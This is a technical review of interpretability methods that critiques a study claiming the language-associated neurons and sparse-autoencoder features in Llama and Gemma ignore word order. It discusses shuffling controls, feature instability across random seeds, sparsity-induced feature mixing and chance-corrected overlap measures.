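Verma and colleagues describe their result in stronger terms in some places than in others. The abstract says that shuffling "has limited effect on unit identity", which is close to what they measured. Their summary of the experiment calls the units "largely insensitive to word order". When they discuss the larger models, they write that the units "fundamentally prioritize surface form over syntactic structure". The argument that leads from the measurement to this last claim can be written as follows:

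1. Shuffling disrupts the syntactic structure of a text but leaves its words, and how often each one occurs, unchanged.
2. A unit that encoded syntactic structure would therefore respond differently to shuffled text.
3. The difference would change the unit's activation rates enough for it to fail the selection rule.
4. Most units meet the selection rule again on shuffled text, in both model families and at both sizes.
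5. Most language-associated units therefore depend little on syntactic structure.
6. Since shuffling preserves the tokens and some of the patterns in how they occur together, the units must mainly reflect these.

The overlap scores directly support only the fourth step. The first three steps are about what shuffling does to a text and how it would affect a syntactic unit, and the last two are conclusions.

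Verma and colleagues base their argument on the units that remain after shuffling, and they are less consistent about those that disappear. They attribute the losses among Llama's SAE features to local distributional patterns and the unstable results in Gemma to sparsity, so they treat neither as evidence of syntax. Yet when they choose neurons for their ablation experiments, they describe those found only with normal text as sensitive to "surface word order and local syntactic structure". If that description is right, some language-associated neurons do respond to syntax. This is compatible with a claim about what the units *mainly* reflect, because an overlap of 0.60 between two sets of equal size means that about a quarter of the original units are no longer selected.

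## Does surviving a shuffle show that a feature ignores syntax?

The overlap that Verma and colleagues measured shows that a unit can be selected even without normal word order. This result is informative because the same selection rules drop most units when the text changes script. The overlap also suggests that counting active language-associated features would still identify the language of a shuffled text.

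The further conclusion that the units ignore syntax depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that a syntactic unit would fail the selection rule on shuffled text, and the second is that shuffled text contains little syntax to respond to.

### Averages can hide a change in what activates a unit

LAPE and SAE-LAPE count how many tokens activate a unit but not which ones, so a unit can keep the same activation rate while responding to completely different words.

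A hypothetical feature is active on whatever word follows a Spanish determiner, such as *el*, *la* or *una*. In *el gato negro persigue una paloma en la plaza* ("the black cat chases a pigeon in the square"), it is active on *gato*, *paloma* and *plaza*. In one random shuffle of the sentence, *paloma la negro el en plaza una persigue gato*, it is still active on three words, but they are now *negro*, *en* and *persigue*, none of which were active before.

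The same thing happens in longer texts. Suppose an example has 30 words, five of them determiners, and the tokenizer splits it into 40 tokens. A feature that is active only on the first token of the word after each determiner has an activation rate of 5/40, or 12.5%. After shuffling, each determiner has a 1 in 30 chance of landing at the end, where no word follows it, so the expected rate falls only to about 12.1%. If the feature is inactive in other languages, its entropy hardly changes either. It still meets SAE-LAPE's requirement of being active on 10% of tokens, and it is active in almost every example. The feature therefore qualifies both before and after shuffling, even though word order alone determines which words activate it.

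A feature that is active on the determiners themselves has the same activation rate of 12.5% and also qualifies twice, but it does ignore word order. The overlap score can't distinguish between these two features. Neither can the activation rates and entropies, so Verma and colleagues' finding that these were almost unchanged doesn't show whether the features ignore word order.

Shuffling would expose a feature with a stricter requirement, such as a determiner followed by a noun. If eight of the 30 words were nouns, the feature's expected rate would drop from 12.5% to about 3%, and it would no longer qualify. The experiment can therefore detect units that need a normal combination of words, but it can miss units that respond to any word in a certain position.

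The invented feature tracks position rather than a grammatical relation, but a syntactic feature could behave the same way. For example, a feature might be active on the word the model treats as the subject of a verb. In shuffled text, this feature can keep its activation rate if the model still treats some word as the subject, even the wrong one, but it will become inactive if the model stops assigning subjects. The overlap scores don't show which of these happens, so that would need to be tested.

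It is unclear how many language-associated units depend on context in this way. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2, an older English model, respond to some single token on its own. The other 24% need context. Even the 76% may depend partly on context, since their response to a token can be stronger or weaker when it appears in a sentence.

Averaging a model's activations can hide the effects of word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares a text's average token vector before and after shuffling, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For the language model T5, the similarity was 0.906 when blocks of eight words changed places and 0.729 when every word could move. The averages for GPT-2 changed less. A stable average can mean that the measure is insensitive to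 word order, so the paper recommends choosing a measure of order sensitivity that suits the question.

### Comparing activations word by word

A stronger test would track each word through the shuffle and compare the unit's activation on it before and after. Repeated words need to be matched by their original positions, so that the first *la* in a sentence isn't confused with the second.

In the 30-word example, the feature for determiners would be active on the same five words before and after shuffling. The feature for words that follow determiners would, on average, stay active on fewer than one of its original five words, because each has only a 5 in 30 chance of following a determiner after the shuffle. The two features give almost opposite results on this test, even though their activation rates are nearly identical.

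The comparison needs a baseline. Llama and Gemma process text from left to right, so a word that moves from the end of a sentence to the beginning loses nearly all its context. This could change a unit's activation even if word order itself has no effect on it. One solution is to put the same unshuffled passage before every version. Another is to shuffle each sentence many times and compare shuffles in which a word has the same position but the words before it are in a different order.

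It would also help to know how much a unit's activation on a word varies between normal sentences. If a Hindi feature's activation on *ne* varies as much between two normal sentences as between a normal sentence and a shuffled one, the change after shuffling is weak evidence that the feature depends on word order.

This test takes little extra computation, because the selection procedure already computes an activation for every token in both versions of the text. The result could support Verma and colleagues. If most surviving units were active on the same words at similar strengths in both versions, that would be much better evidence than the overlap alone that these units depend on tokens, script or the general language of the context.

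### What a word shuffle preserves

Even a word-by-word comparison would show only whether a unit depends on word order, which is just one part of syntax. Shuffling whole words leaves four kinds of information in the text.

Shuffling whole words keeps the pieces of each word together and in order. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* gives the example of the Czech word *maluje* ("paints"), which a tokenizer might split into *ma* and *luje*. A unit that is active on *luje* only after *ma* depends on token order, but shuffling words would not affect it. The same study trained small models on shuffled text in ten European languages and found that the text was harder to predict when the shuffling also broke up words. The difference was largest in the Balto-Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to have more pieces.

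Inflection also survives shuffling the words. In the Czech sentence *Robot maluje kočku* ("The robot paints the cat"), the ending of *kočku* marks the cat as the object. All six orders of the three words are grammatical and have the same basic meaning. A unit that tracked Czech objects and stayed active on *kočku* after a shuffle would be responding correctly to syntax that was still there.

Shuffling also leaves function words in the text, although they may no longer be next to the words they belong to. Andrylie and colleagues found German features whose descriptions mention verb-final clauses and the words that introduce them. A shuffled German text still contains *weil* ("because") and *dass* ("that"), and usually the verbs too. A unit could respond to these words as a sign of a subordinate clause, even when the clause is out of order.

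Finally, a shuffled sentence still contains the same words, which preserves much of the topic and often leaves enough information to work out who did what, as with "Mohan", "book" and "read".

Even so, models may handle shuffled text poorly. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* compared five languages with relatively free word order, including Czech and Finnish, with five stricter ones, including English and French. As a group, the freer languages were no more robust to complete shuffling (p = 0.55). So richer inflection doesn't by itself make up for lost word order, at least in next-token prediction.

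### Finer alterations

Other alterations could show which kind of information a unit needs:

| Alteration | What it preserves | What a unit that stops responding may need |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle tokens instead of words | The tokens in each sentence and their frequencies | The order of pieces within words, or of the words themselves |
| Shuffle words within each phrase | Which words form a phrase, and the order of the phrases | Word order inside phrases |
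| Shuffle blocks of several words | Word order inside each block | Longer-range order |
| Shuffle content words only | The positions of function words | Particular content words in particular positions |
| Swap words with the words that depend on them | All the words, and the positions of many of them | The order of grammatically related words |
| Replace every word with its dictionary form | Word order | Inflection |
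| Replace content words with others of the same grammatical type | Word order, function words and grammar | Particular words or word combinations |

Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tried several of these on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. Both models predict a hidden word from the text on either side of it. The researchers hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language and counted how often the model recovered it exactly. XLM-R's accuracy was as follows:

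| Language | Normal text | All words shuffled | Only content words shuffled | Related words swapped | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 33.3% |

Shuffling every word made the task nearly impossible in all of these languages, including Russian, despite its case endings. The partial alterations are more informative. Shuffling the content words moved only 16% of the words in the English sentences, but it reduced XLM-R's accuracy by almost half. Swapping grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, reduced accuracy much more in English than in German. Feldman and colleagues think that German word forms and function words may reduce the effect. Replacing words with their dictionary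 forms made no real difference in Chinese, where words hardly change form, but it more than halved accuracy in German and Russian.

These figures are for whole models, so they don't show what any one unit encodes. But researchers could rerun LAPE and SAE-LAPE on each altered text. A unit that was still selected after a full shuffle, but not after dictionary forms replaced the original words, would probably depend on inflection, and it would be wrong to call it insensitive to syntax.

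Feldman and colleagues also warn that shuffling both reorders words and makes sentences less well formed. A unit may therefore fail to survive a shuffle because the text is strange, rather than because the unit depends on a particular grammatical relation. Replacing content words, as Padovani and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem because the sentences stay grammatical, though they are often nonsense.

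### How were Chinese, Japanese and Thai split into words?

Verma and colleagues report that they randomly permuted the words within each prompt, but they don't say how they identified words in languages written without spaces between them. The high overlap in Chinese, Japanese and Thai is hard to interpret without knowing how they did this.

If the shuffle split text at spaces, it could at most have swapped the two sentences in most Chinese and Japanese examples. Thai uses spaces between some phrases and sentences, so the shuffle could have moved whole phrases but not changed the word order inside them. The high overlap would then be poor evidence about whether the features depend on word order.

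If they used software to identify words, the results would be comparable to those for English. If they shuffled individual characters instead, they would have broken up many words, and the high overlap would be stronger evidence that the units ignore order.

A simple check would be to report how many words changed position, as Feldman and colleagues did. Their Chinese text came with word boundaries already marked, and their full shuffle moved 95% of the words. XLM-R's accuracy fell to 2.5%, so a real word shuffle does disrupt Chinese for at least one multilingual model. Verma and colleagues don't give a similar figure, so the question remains open.

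For now, the safer evidence comes from Korean, Russian and Bulgarian, which use spaces and also had high overlap. But shuffling removes more information about who did what from Bulgarian than from the other two. Korean particles that mark subjects and objects are attached to the noun, so they move with it, as Russian case endings do. Bulgarian nouns have lost most of their case endings, although verbs still agree with their subjects. The high overlap in Bulgarian is therefore harder to explain by surviving grammar, which makes it some of the better evidence for Verma and colleagues' view.

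### Training on shuffled text

In 2021 and 2022, researchers had a similar debate about whole models. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examined how much a model needs normal word order during training. The researchers trained copies of RoBERTa, an English model that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia. In one version of the text, they shuffled every sentence so that no word kept its original position. In others, they shuffled the sentences but kept some groups of two, three or four words intact. For a baseline, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which removed information about which words occur together.

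They then gave each model further training on several language tasks, using text in normal order. On average, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored 3.3 percentage points below the normal model, while the baseline scored 18 points below it. Even on PAWS, a test in which swapping two words can change the answer, the shuffled model reached 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normal model. Sinha and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence statistics explain most of the benefit of the original training.

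The gap was much larger on a direct test of grammar, without further training. The models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained with groups of four words intact was only 1.3 points behind the normal model on the language tasks, but it chose the correct verb 66.9% of the time. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) later used probes and found that the fully shuffled model also represents grammatical relations less well.

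So a measure can stay almost unchanged even when a model has lost a lot of grammatical information. The number of units that qualify both before and after shuffling could be such a measure. The comparison is limited, though, because Llama and Gemma were trained on normal text and given shuffled sentences only during testing. They could learn grammar in training, and the question is whether the selected units use it.

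### Order information that survived

The shuffled models encoded more information about word order than their training text seemed to provide. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) ran Sinha and colleagues' models on normal sentences and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the models' representations of two words, which word came first. With 5,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.7% of the time for the normal model, 65.0% for the shuffled one, and 53.4%, little better than chance, for a model that had no information about positions during training.

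Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of each word therefore stayed in order, so the model still benefited from learning how neighbouring positions relate. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained smaller models, shuffling the words preserved more order information than shuffling the tokens.

Shuffling also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance. This happens more often in short sentences, so they keep more of their original order. Even shuffling tokens didn't remove every clue, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

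Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tasks. The shuffled model scored an average of only 1.75 points below the normal one on two of them, but 8.1 points below on a group that depended more on context. One task in that group uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the model must work out who "he" is. The words alone, without their order, don't show whether Sid or Mark did the explaining.

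The finding about word pieces is the most relevant to language-associated units. Shuffling the tokens would separate units that respond to single tokens from those that need a sequence, such as *luje* after *ma*.

### Recovering the order from the words

A model might also be able to recover the original order of a shuffled sentence. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested how often this is possible in English. Its method starts with the words in random order, then repeatedly cuts the sentence into pieces and rearranges them, keeping a new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. It stops when it finds no more improvements.

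They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Wikipedia sentences of five to nine words without punctuation, the reconstructed order scored 77.4 against the original, compared with 31.4 for sentences of 40 to 49 words. Human readers judged that more than half of the reconstructed sentences with fewer than 20 words meant the same as the original or something similar.

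In another experiment, Whitammer and colleagues gave GPT-2 a sequence of 43 tokens in normal order, followed by seven tokens whose order was unknown. There are 5,040 ways to arrange seven tokens, but GPT-2 assigned the highest probability to the true order 83% of the time. When they weighted each order by its probability, GPT-2 predicted the next token correctly 36.3% of the time, nearly as often as with the true order (38.1%). When they treated all the orders as equally likely, its accuracy fell to 14.3%.

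Removing word order from a text doesn't necessarily remove the information needed to recover its syntax. If a model partly reconstructed the sentence, syntactic units could respond to the reconstruction. But Llama and Gemma probably don't do much of this in normal use. Whitammer and colleagues' search scored about 67 million word sequences for 2,416 sentences, or nearly 28,000 per sentence. Llama processes a shuffled sentence once, from left to right, and computes a unit's activation on each word before it reaches the words that follow.

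BERT, another model that uses the text on both sides of a word, showed a similar pattern. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was right 83.7% of the time with normal text, 65.5% with randomly ordered words, and 79.4% with the reconstructed order. The shuffled words still contained nearly all the necessary information, but BERT couldn't make full use of it until a separate search had put them back in order. Whitammer and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for other languages.

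### Shuffling in recent decoder models

Most of these studies used older models, but a recent one tested large decoder models, which generate text from left to right as Llama and Gemma do. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3.1 32B, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) write out their reasoning on a set of problems. They then altered the reasoning and asked the model that wrote it to answer immediately.

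| Task and model | Normal reasoning | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, OLMo | 78.0% | 77.7% | 1.3% |
| Maths, GPT-OSS | 91.3% | 62.2% | 3.3% |
| Maths, DeepSeek | 88.7% | 89.7% | 16.3% |
| Programming, OLMo | 55.9% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Programming, GPT-OSS | 50.3% | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| Programming, DeepSeek | 63.5% | 27.2% | 20.8% |

On the maths problems, shuffling the words barely affected two of the three models. It also had little effect on a version of OLMo without instruction training, so Chen and colleagues attribute this robustness to the models' original training. But the reasoning often contains the final answer, a single number that a model can find in shuffled text without using much grammar. Shuffling tokens instead of words did far more damage, which again shows that intact words preserve much of the information.

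On the programming task, by contrast, OLMo solved fewer problems with shuffled reasoning than with no reasoning (7.6%), and the other two models also did much worse than with normal reasoning. A model that seems unaffected by word order on one task can therefore depend heavily on it in another. Selecting language-associated units by their average activation rates is more like the maths task, because a unit can be selected without the original word order even if that order affects its activation on individual words.

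## How can sparsity and small feature counts mislead?

The overlap between two small sets of features can vary a great deal by chance. A simple model shows how much. Suppose that each selected feature has a 90% chance of meeting the selection rule again on shuffled text, regardless of what happens to the others, and that a new feature takes the place of each one that drops out. If the original set has n features and K of them remain, the Jaccard similarity is

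J = K / (2n − K)

With 100 features, about 90 remain and the similarity is about 0.82, give or take 0.05. With three features, the similarity can take only four values: 1 if all three remain (73% of the time), 0.5 if two remain (24%), 0.2 if one remains (3%) and 0 if none do (0.1%). So 27% of the time it is 0.5 or lower, even though each feature is as robust as in the larger set. In a comparison of 15 languages with three features each, at least one language would have a similarity of 0.2 or lower about a third of the time.

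A high overlap in a small set is equally weak evidence that the features ignore word order. If each feature had only a 60% chance of remaining, all three would still remain 22% of the time, giving a perfect similarity of 1. The following table uses 0.7 as the dividing line, since Verma and colleagues describe the more stable languages as often exceeding it:

| Features in the set | Chance of 0.7 or less when each feature has a 90% chance of remaining | Chance of more than 0.7 when each has a 60% chance |
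|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 22% |
| 13 | 13% | 6% |
| 36 | 6% | Under 1% |
| 100 | 1% | Almost zero |

The middle rows use realistic feature counts. Andrylie and colleagues found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B, an average of 36 per language, with 13 for German. That average is only about two features per layer across the model's 16 layers, so we can learn very little from an overlap score for one language in one layer.

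The model also underestimates the variation, because it treats the features as independent. Andrylie and colleagues found that the features for a language tend to be active on the same tokens, and that some have moderately or highly correlated activation strengths. Shuffling could therefore remove several from the selection together. If the outcomes for any two features, kept or removed, had a correlation of just 0.1, the typical variation in the number remaining out of 100 would rise from 3 to about 10, and the variation in the similarity would roughly triple.

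### Features close to a threshold

A feature can also drop out after a very small change in its activity. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of Spanish tokens and 23% of Portuguese tokens. The 80% rule that Verma and colleagues used sets the threshold for sharing at 24%, so the feature counts as Spanish only. If shuffling raises the Portuguese rate to 24%, the feature becomes shared, and a comparison limited to single-language features counts it as lost from Spanish even though its activity on Spanish text hasn't changed.

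With Andrylie and colleagues' threshold of 50%, the cutoff would be 15%, and the feature would count as shared both times. Features whose second rate is near 15% would then be at risk of changing classification. Any fixed threshold has this problem, but the number of features affected depends on how many lie close to it.

The requirement that a feature be active in 98% of examples is similarly sensitive. For a language with 997 examples, a feature may be inactive in at most 19. A feature that is inactive in 15 examples of normal text and 20 of shuffled text can therefore fail after shuffling because of a difference of five short texts, unless it passes in another language.

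Threshold crossings might explain some of the instability that Verma and colleagues found among Llama's SAE features for Latin-script languages, although they didn't test this. Spanish and Portuguese share an alphabet, many word pieces and much of their vocabulary, so a feature that is often active in one is likely to be active in the other. Andrylie and colleagues found that the Romance languages have an especially large proportion of their shared features in common. None of the other languages they studied is that similar to Thai. A Thai feature's second-highest rate may be so close to zero that no plausible change would bring it near the 80% line.

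This could also explain why neurons are more stable. LAPE assigns a neuron to Spanish if its activation rate in Spanish exceeds a fixed cut-off, whatever its rate in Portuguese. A small rise in the Portuguese rate slightly increases the neuron's entropy, but the neuron stays in the Spanish set as long as it remains among the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Some evidence points the other way. Russian and Bulgarian are related and share an alphabet and many features, so their features should also be prone to crossing the 80% line, yet both languages had high overlap. Gemma's SAE features follow the same 80% rule and show no clear weakness in Latin-script languages, although there are so few of them that this is hard to interpret.

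Researchers could test this explanation by recording which rule each lost feature failed and by how much, and by repeating the comparison with thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90%. The Latin-script losses would be weak evidence about local word patterns if they came mostly from features that had moved by a percentage point or two. Verma and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing if the lost features had become much less active on Spanish.

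### Differences between the conditions

Verma and colleagues compare neurons with SAE features and Llama with Gemma, but several parts of the procedure change along with the type of unit or the model:

| | Neurons | Llama SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per token | No fixed limit | 32 | At most 200, after an added cut |
| SAE training text | None | Web text in five European languages, mostly English | Mainly English |
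| Frequency rule | Above the 95th percentile of all rates in some language | 10% of tokens and 98% of examples in some language | Same as for Llama |
| Number selected | The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy | Every feature that passes | Every feature that passes |
| Languages assigned | Every language above the same cut-off | Every language with at least 80% of the highest rate | Same as for Llama |
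| Languages per unit in the pooled comparison | Up to three | Up to three | Up to five |

Verma and colleagues may be right that redundancy made the neurons more stable than the SAE features, but the different selection rules could produce the same contrast. The neuron sets are also larger, so chance should cause less variation in their overlap. LAPE selects about 1,300 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, more than twice the number of language-specific features that Andrylie and colleagues found in the same model. Selecting neurons and features with the same rule, and comparing sets of the same size, would help separate these explanations.

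Llama's TopK SAEs keep only the 32 strongest features on each token. Shuffled text is unusual, and if it strongly activated some other features, they could push a language-associated feature out of the top 32 even though its own value had hardly changed. Gemma's JumpReLU SAEs have no such competition by default, but Verma and colleagues introduced some by limiting each token to 200 active features. The limit affects only tokens that would otherwise exceed it, and they describe the resulting variance as minor.

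The limit of 200 also means that at most 2,000 features per layer in Gemma can qualify by being active on 10% of a language's tokens, compared with 320 in Llama. This limit therefore can't explain the shortage of features in Gemma.

Gemma's SAEs come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection. For the feed-forward step in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, it includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 66,000 features, each at several levels of sparsity. Verma and colleagues don't say which width or sparsity level they chose. Repeating the shuffling experiment on the other versions would show whether the number of features, or their overlap, depends on that choice, and wouldn't require training new SAEs.

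### Would another SAE have the same features?

An SAE's weights start at random values, and different starting values can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets these values. They then paired features across the two SAEs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both paired with those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

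Separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, had only 30% of their features in common. For SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, the overlap was 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had good automatic explanations, so a sensible description doesn't mean that a second SAE would find the same feature.

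Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap between seeds fell when they increased the dictionary size or the number of active features per token, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs were less consistent than the older ReLU SAEs, which use a penalty to keep activations sparse.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often a feature from one had a close match in the other 95. The average was about 75%, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules were different. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a clear difference:

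| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that almost never reappeared | Features that almost always reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

ReLU SAEs gave the most reproducible features but reconstructed the model's activations less well, as measured by variance explained. With more training, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell, but it levelled off at around 8% when the researchers trained the main TopK setting on ten billion tokens.

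None of this can directly cause a difference between normal and shuffled text in Verma and colleagues' experiment, because they used the same SAE for both, but it does affect how far the result generalizes. Andrylie and colleagues report that all the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B used a seed of 0, and Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma collection used the same seed. Each layer's result therefore depends on a single SAE. A language with three features in that SAE might have five with another seed, some of them new, and their overlap under shuffling might be different.

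Language-associated features may be more reproducible than most because they are active more often. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features appeared in all nine SAEs, although some unmatched features were also active quite often. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, features that almost always reappeared were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never did. SAE-LAPE only selects features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in some language. But neither reproducibility study looked at multilingual features, and a feature that is active on 10% of Thai tokens may have been rare in the mostly European text used to train the SAE.

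Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features, the ones another SAE is least likely to contain, look more like detectors of particular strings than stable features do. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic explanations of 38.9% of the unstable features but only 11.3% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable features' explanations and 32.0% of the stable ones'. The explanations of stable features also referred more often to syntactic roles and constructions. Counting token-like and syntax-like features in a single SAE could therefore give a misleading picture of what the model represents.

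Automatic explanations of features call for some caution because they can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues found this when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, where almost no features were stable.

As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. But each SAE divided that region into different directions. SAEs could therefore reliably preserve information about Spanish while each splitting it up differently. If so, it would be better to compare the whole region that the Spanish features cover before and after shuffling, because the result would depend less on how one SAE divided it.

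### Too few active features

An SAE can also produce the wrong features consistently. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that this happens when too few features can be active at once. Suppose a model has one direction for Devanagari script and another for case markers, and an SAE may use only one feature per token. On the token *ne*, both directions are present with a strength of 1. A feature that represents only the script misses the case-marker direction, which gives a squared error of 1, while a feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs both with no error.

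The mixed feature has a squared error of 0.5 instead of 0 on Devanagari tokens that aren't case markers. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in a simplified SAE with two features, some mixing reduces the average error if the two directions sometimes occur together. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards a mixture, even though the mixture misdescribes the model.

They showed the effect on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active features recovered all 50 correctly. An SAE limited to five active features mixed them up, and the most frequent features were affected most. Yet its reconstruction error was lower (2.73) than that of an SAE with the correct features and the same limit (4.88).

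In real models the correct features are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the level of sparsity at which the SAE's directions overlapped least and simple classifiers worked best on its features. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B and one layer of Gemma 2 2B, that level was around 200 active features per token, whereas the Llama SAEs that Verma and colleagues used allow 32.

The figure of 200 is a rough target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their overlap measure is better at detecting a level that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. They tested SAEs they had trained with 32,768 features, on classification tasks that didn't involve identifying languages. But they expect narrower dictionaries to need fewer active features, so the larger dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B would be unlikely to need fewer than 200. Limiting Gemma's features to the strongest 200 doesn't solve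 the problem, because it doesn't change the directions the SAE has already learned.

Language-associated features seem especially vulnerable to mixing because they are frequent and tend to occur together. A mixed feature for Devanagari script and case markers could easily survive shuffling, which leaves the script unchanged. The overlap score would then make the feature look insensitive to syntax, even though part of its direction represented a grammatical category. Mixing could also make a largely grammatical feature disappear when the text changes script. The neuron results are a useful check because they don't depend on an SAE, but single neurons can be mixtures too.

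Both studies of random seeds found that TopK SAEs with fewer active features were more consistent, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active features lead to mixtures. These results are compatible because SAEs trained with different seeds can learn the same mixture. Agreement between seeds is therefore necessary but not sufficient for treating a feature as a real part of the model.

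### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated selections can overlap by chance, and Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for this. Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem in feature selection, where an algorithm picks the most useful variables from a dataset. According to *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), they had proposed at least 16 measures of how consistent such selections are, and only the one by Nogueira and colleagues had all five properties a good measure should have.

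Two of these properties matter most here. As *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) explains, random selections should have an expected score of zero, and the measure should work for sets of different sizes. Nogueira and colleagues' measure is

stability = 1 − v / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

Here d is the number of features available and k is the average number selected. For each feature, the measure takes the variance in whether the runs select it, and v is the average of these variances over all d features. As *FSDEM* (2024) notes, the score is 1 at best and 0 for random selection. For two sets of equal size, the formula simplifies to

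stability = 1 − (share of features lost) / (1 − k/d)

Correcting a stability measure for chance can make a large difference when few features are available. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several measures on all 16,384 ways of choosing two sets from seven features, and the one uncorrected measure behaved very differently from the others.

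For an SAE, the chance-corrected overlap between two selections depends on which features count as candidates. Suppose two runs each select 50 features in a layer and share 30. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.43, and the second run retains 60% of the first run's features. If all 131,072 features in the layer are candidates, chance overlap is almost zero and the corrected score is 0.60. But most of those features could never be selected, because they are rarely active. If only 200 are active often enough to be candidates, two random selections would share about 12 features, and the corrected score falls to 0.47.

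Chance overlap can also be estimated for neurons. LAPE's cut-off is the 95th percentile of all activation rates, so at least 5% of neurons must exceed it in some language. In Llama 3.2 1B, that is about 6,550 neurons. If these were the only candidates, two random selections of 1,300 would share about a fifth of their neurons, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11. The similarity would be lower with more candidates. Verma and colleagues' figure of about 0.60 under shuffling is far higher, so correcting for chance wouldn't overturn their finding that most units qualify again.

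### Measuring the noise

Conversely, even two samples of normal text won't produce exactly the same units. Verma and colleagues selected units only once from each version of the text, so their results don't show how much overlap to expect when word order hasn't changed. If two normal samples had a similarity of 0.65, 79% of the units would remain without any shuffling, compared with 75% at a similarity of 0.60, so shuffling would account for only a small part of the loss. At a similarity of 0.95, 97% would remain, and shuffling would account for almost all of the loss.

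A fair comparison needs two text samples, A and B, from the same sources. Researchers would select units from A, from B in normal order, and from B with the words shuffled. The overlap between the units from A and those from normal B is the baseline for the overlap between A and shuffled B. Both overlaps involve the same sentences, so the difference between them should come mainly from word order. Comparing Verma and colleagues' existing score with this baseline would be less reliable, because their normal and shuffled texts contain the same sentences and so vary less than two separate samples would.

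This design also deals with a selection bias. Some units qualify in the first sample only because their activation rates happen to be slightly higher there than usual. These units are likely to fail on any second sample, whatever its word order. Enough text should be available, since Verma and colleagues used only 1,000 examples per language from XNLI's much larger training set.

Shuffling each text many times would show how much the results depend on the particular random order. If the shuffled versions of a text gave nearly the same units as each other, but different ones from normal text, normal word order would have a consistent effect. If the shuffled versions differed from each other as much as they did from normal text, many of the lost units would probably be close to a threshold.

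Researchers also need to compare languages and types of unit at the same set size. If one language has 40 features and another has five, they can draw five at random from the 40, calculate the share that remains, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often a result as low as that of the language with five features would occur by chance.

Each score should also have a confidence interval. If three out of three features remain, a standard 95% interval for the underlying chance of remaining runs from 29% to 100%. If 90 out of 100 remain, it runs from 82% to 95%. These intervals treat features as independent. Resampling the sentences and repeating the whole selection each time would be better, because features can drop out together.

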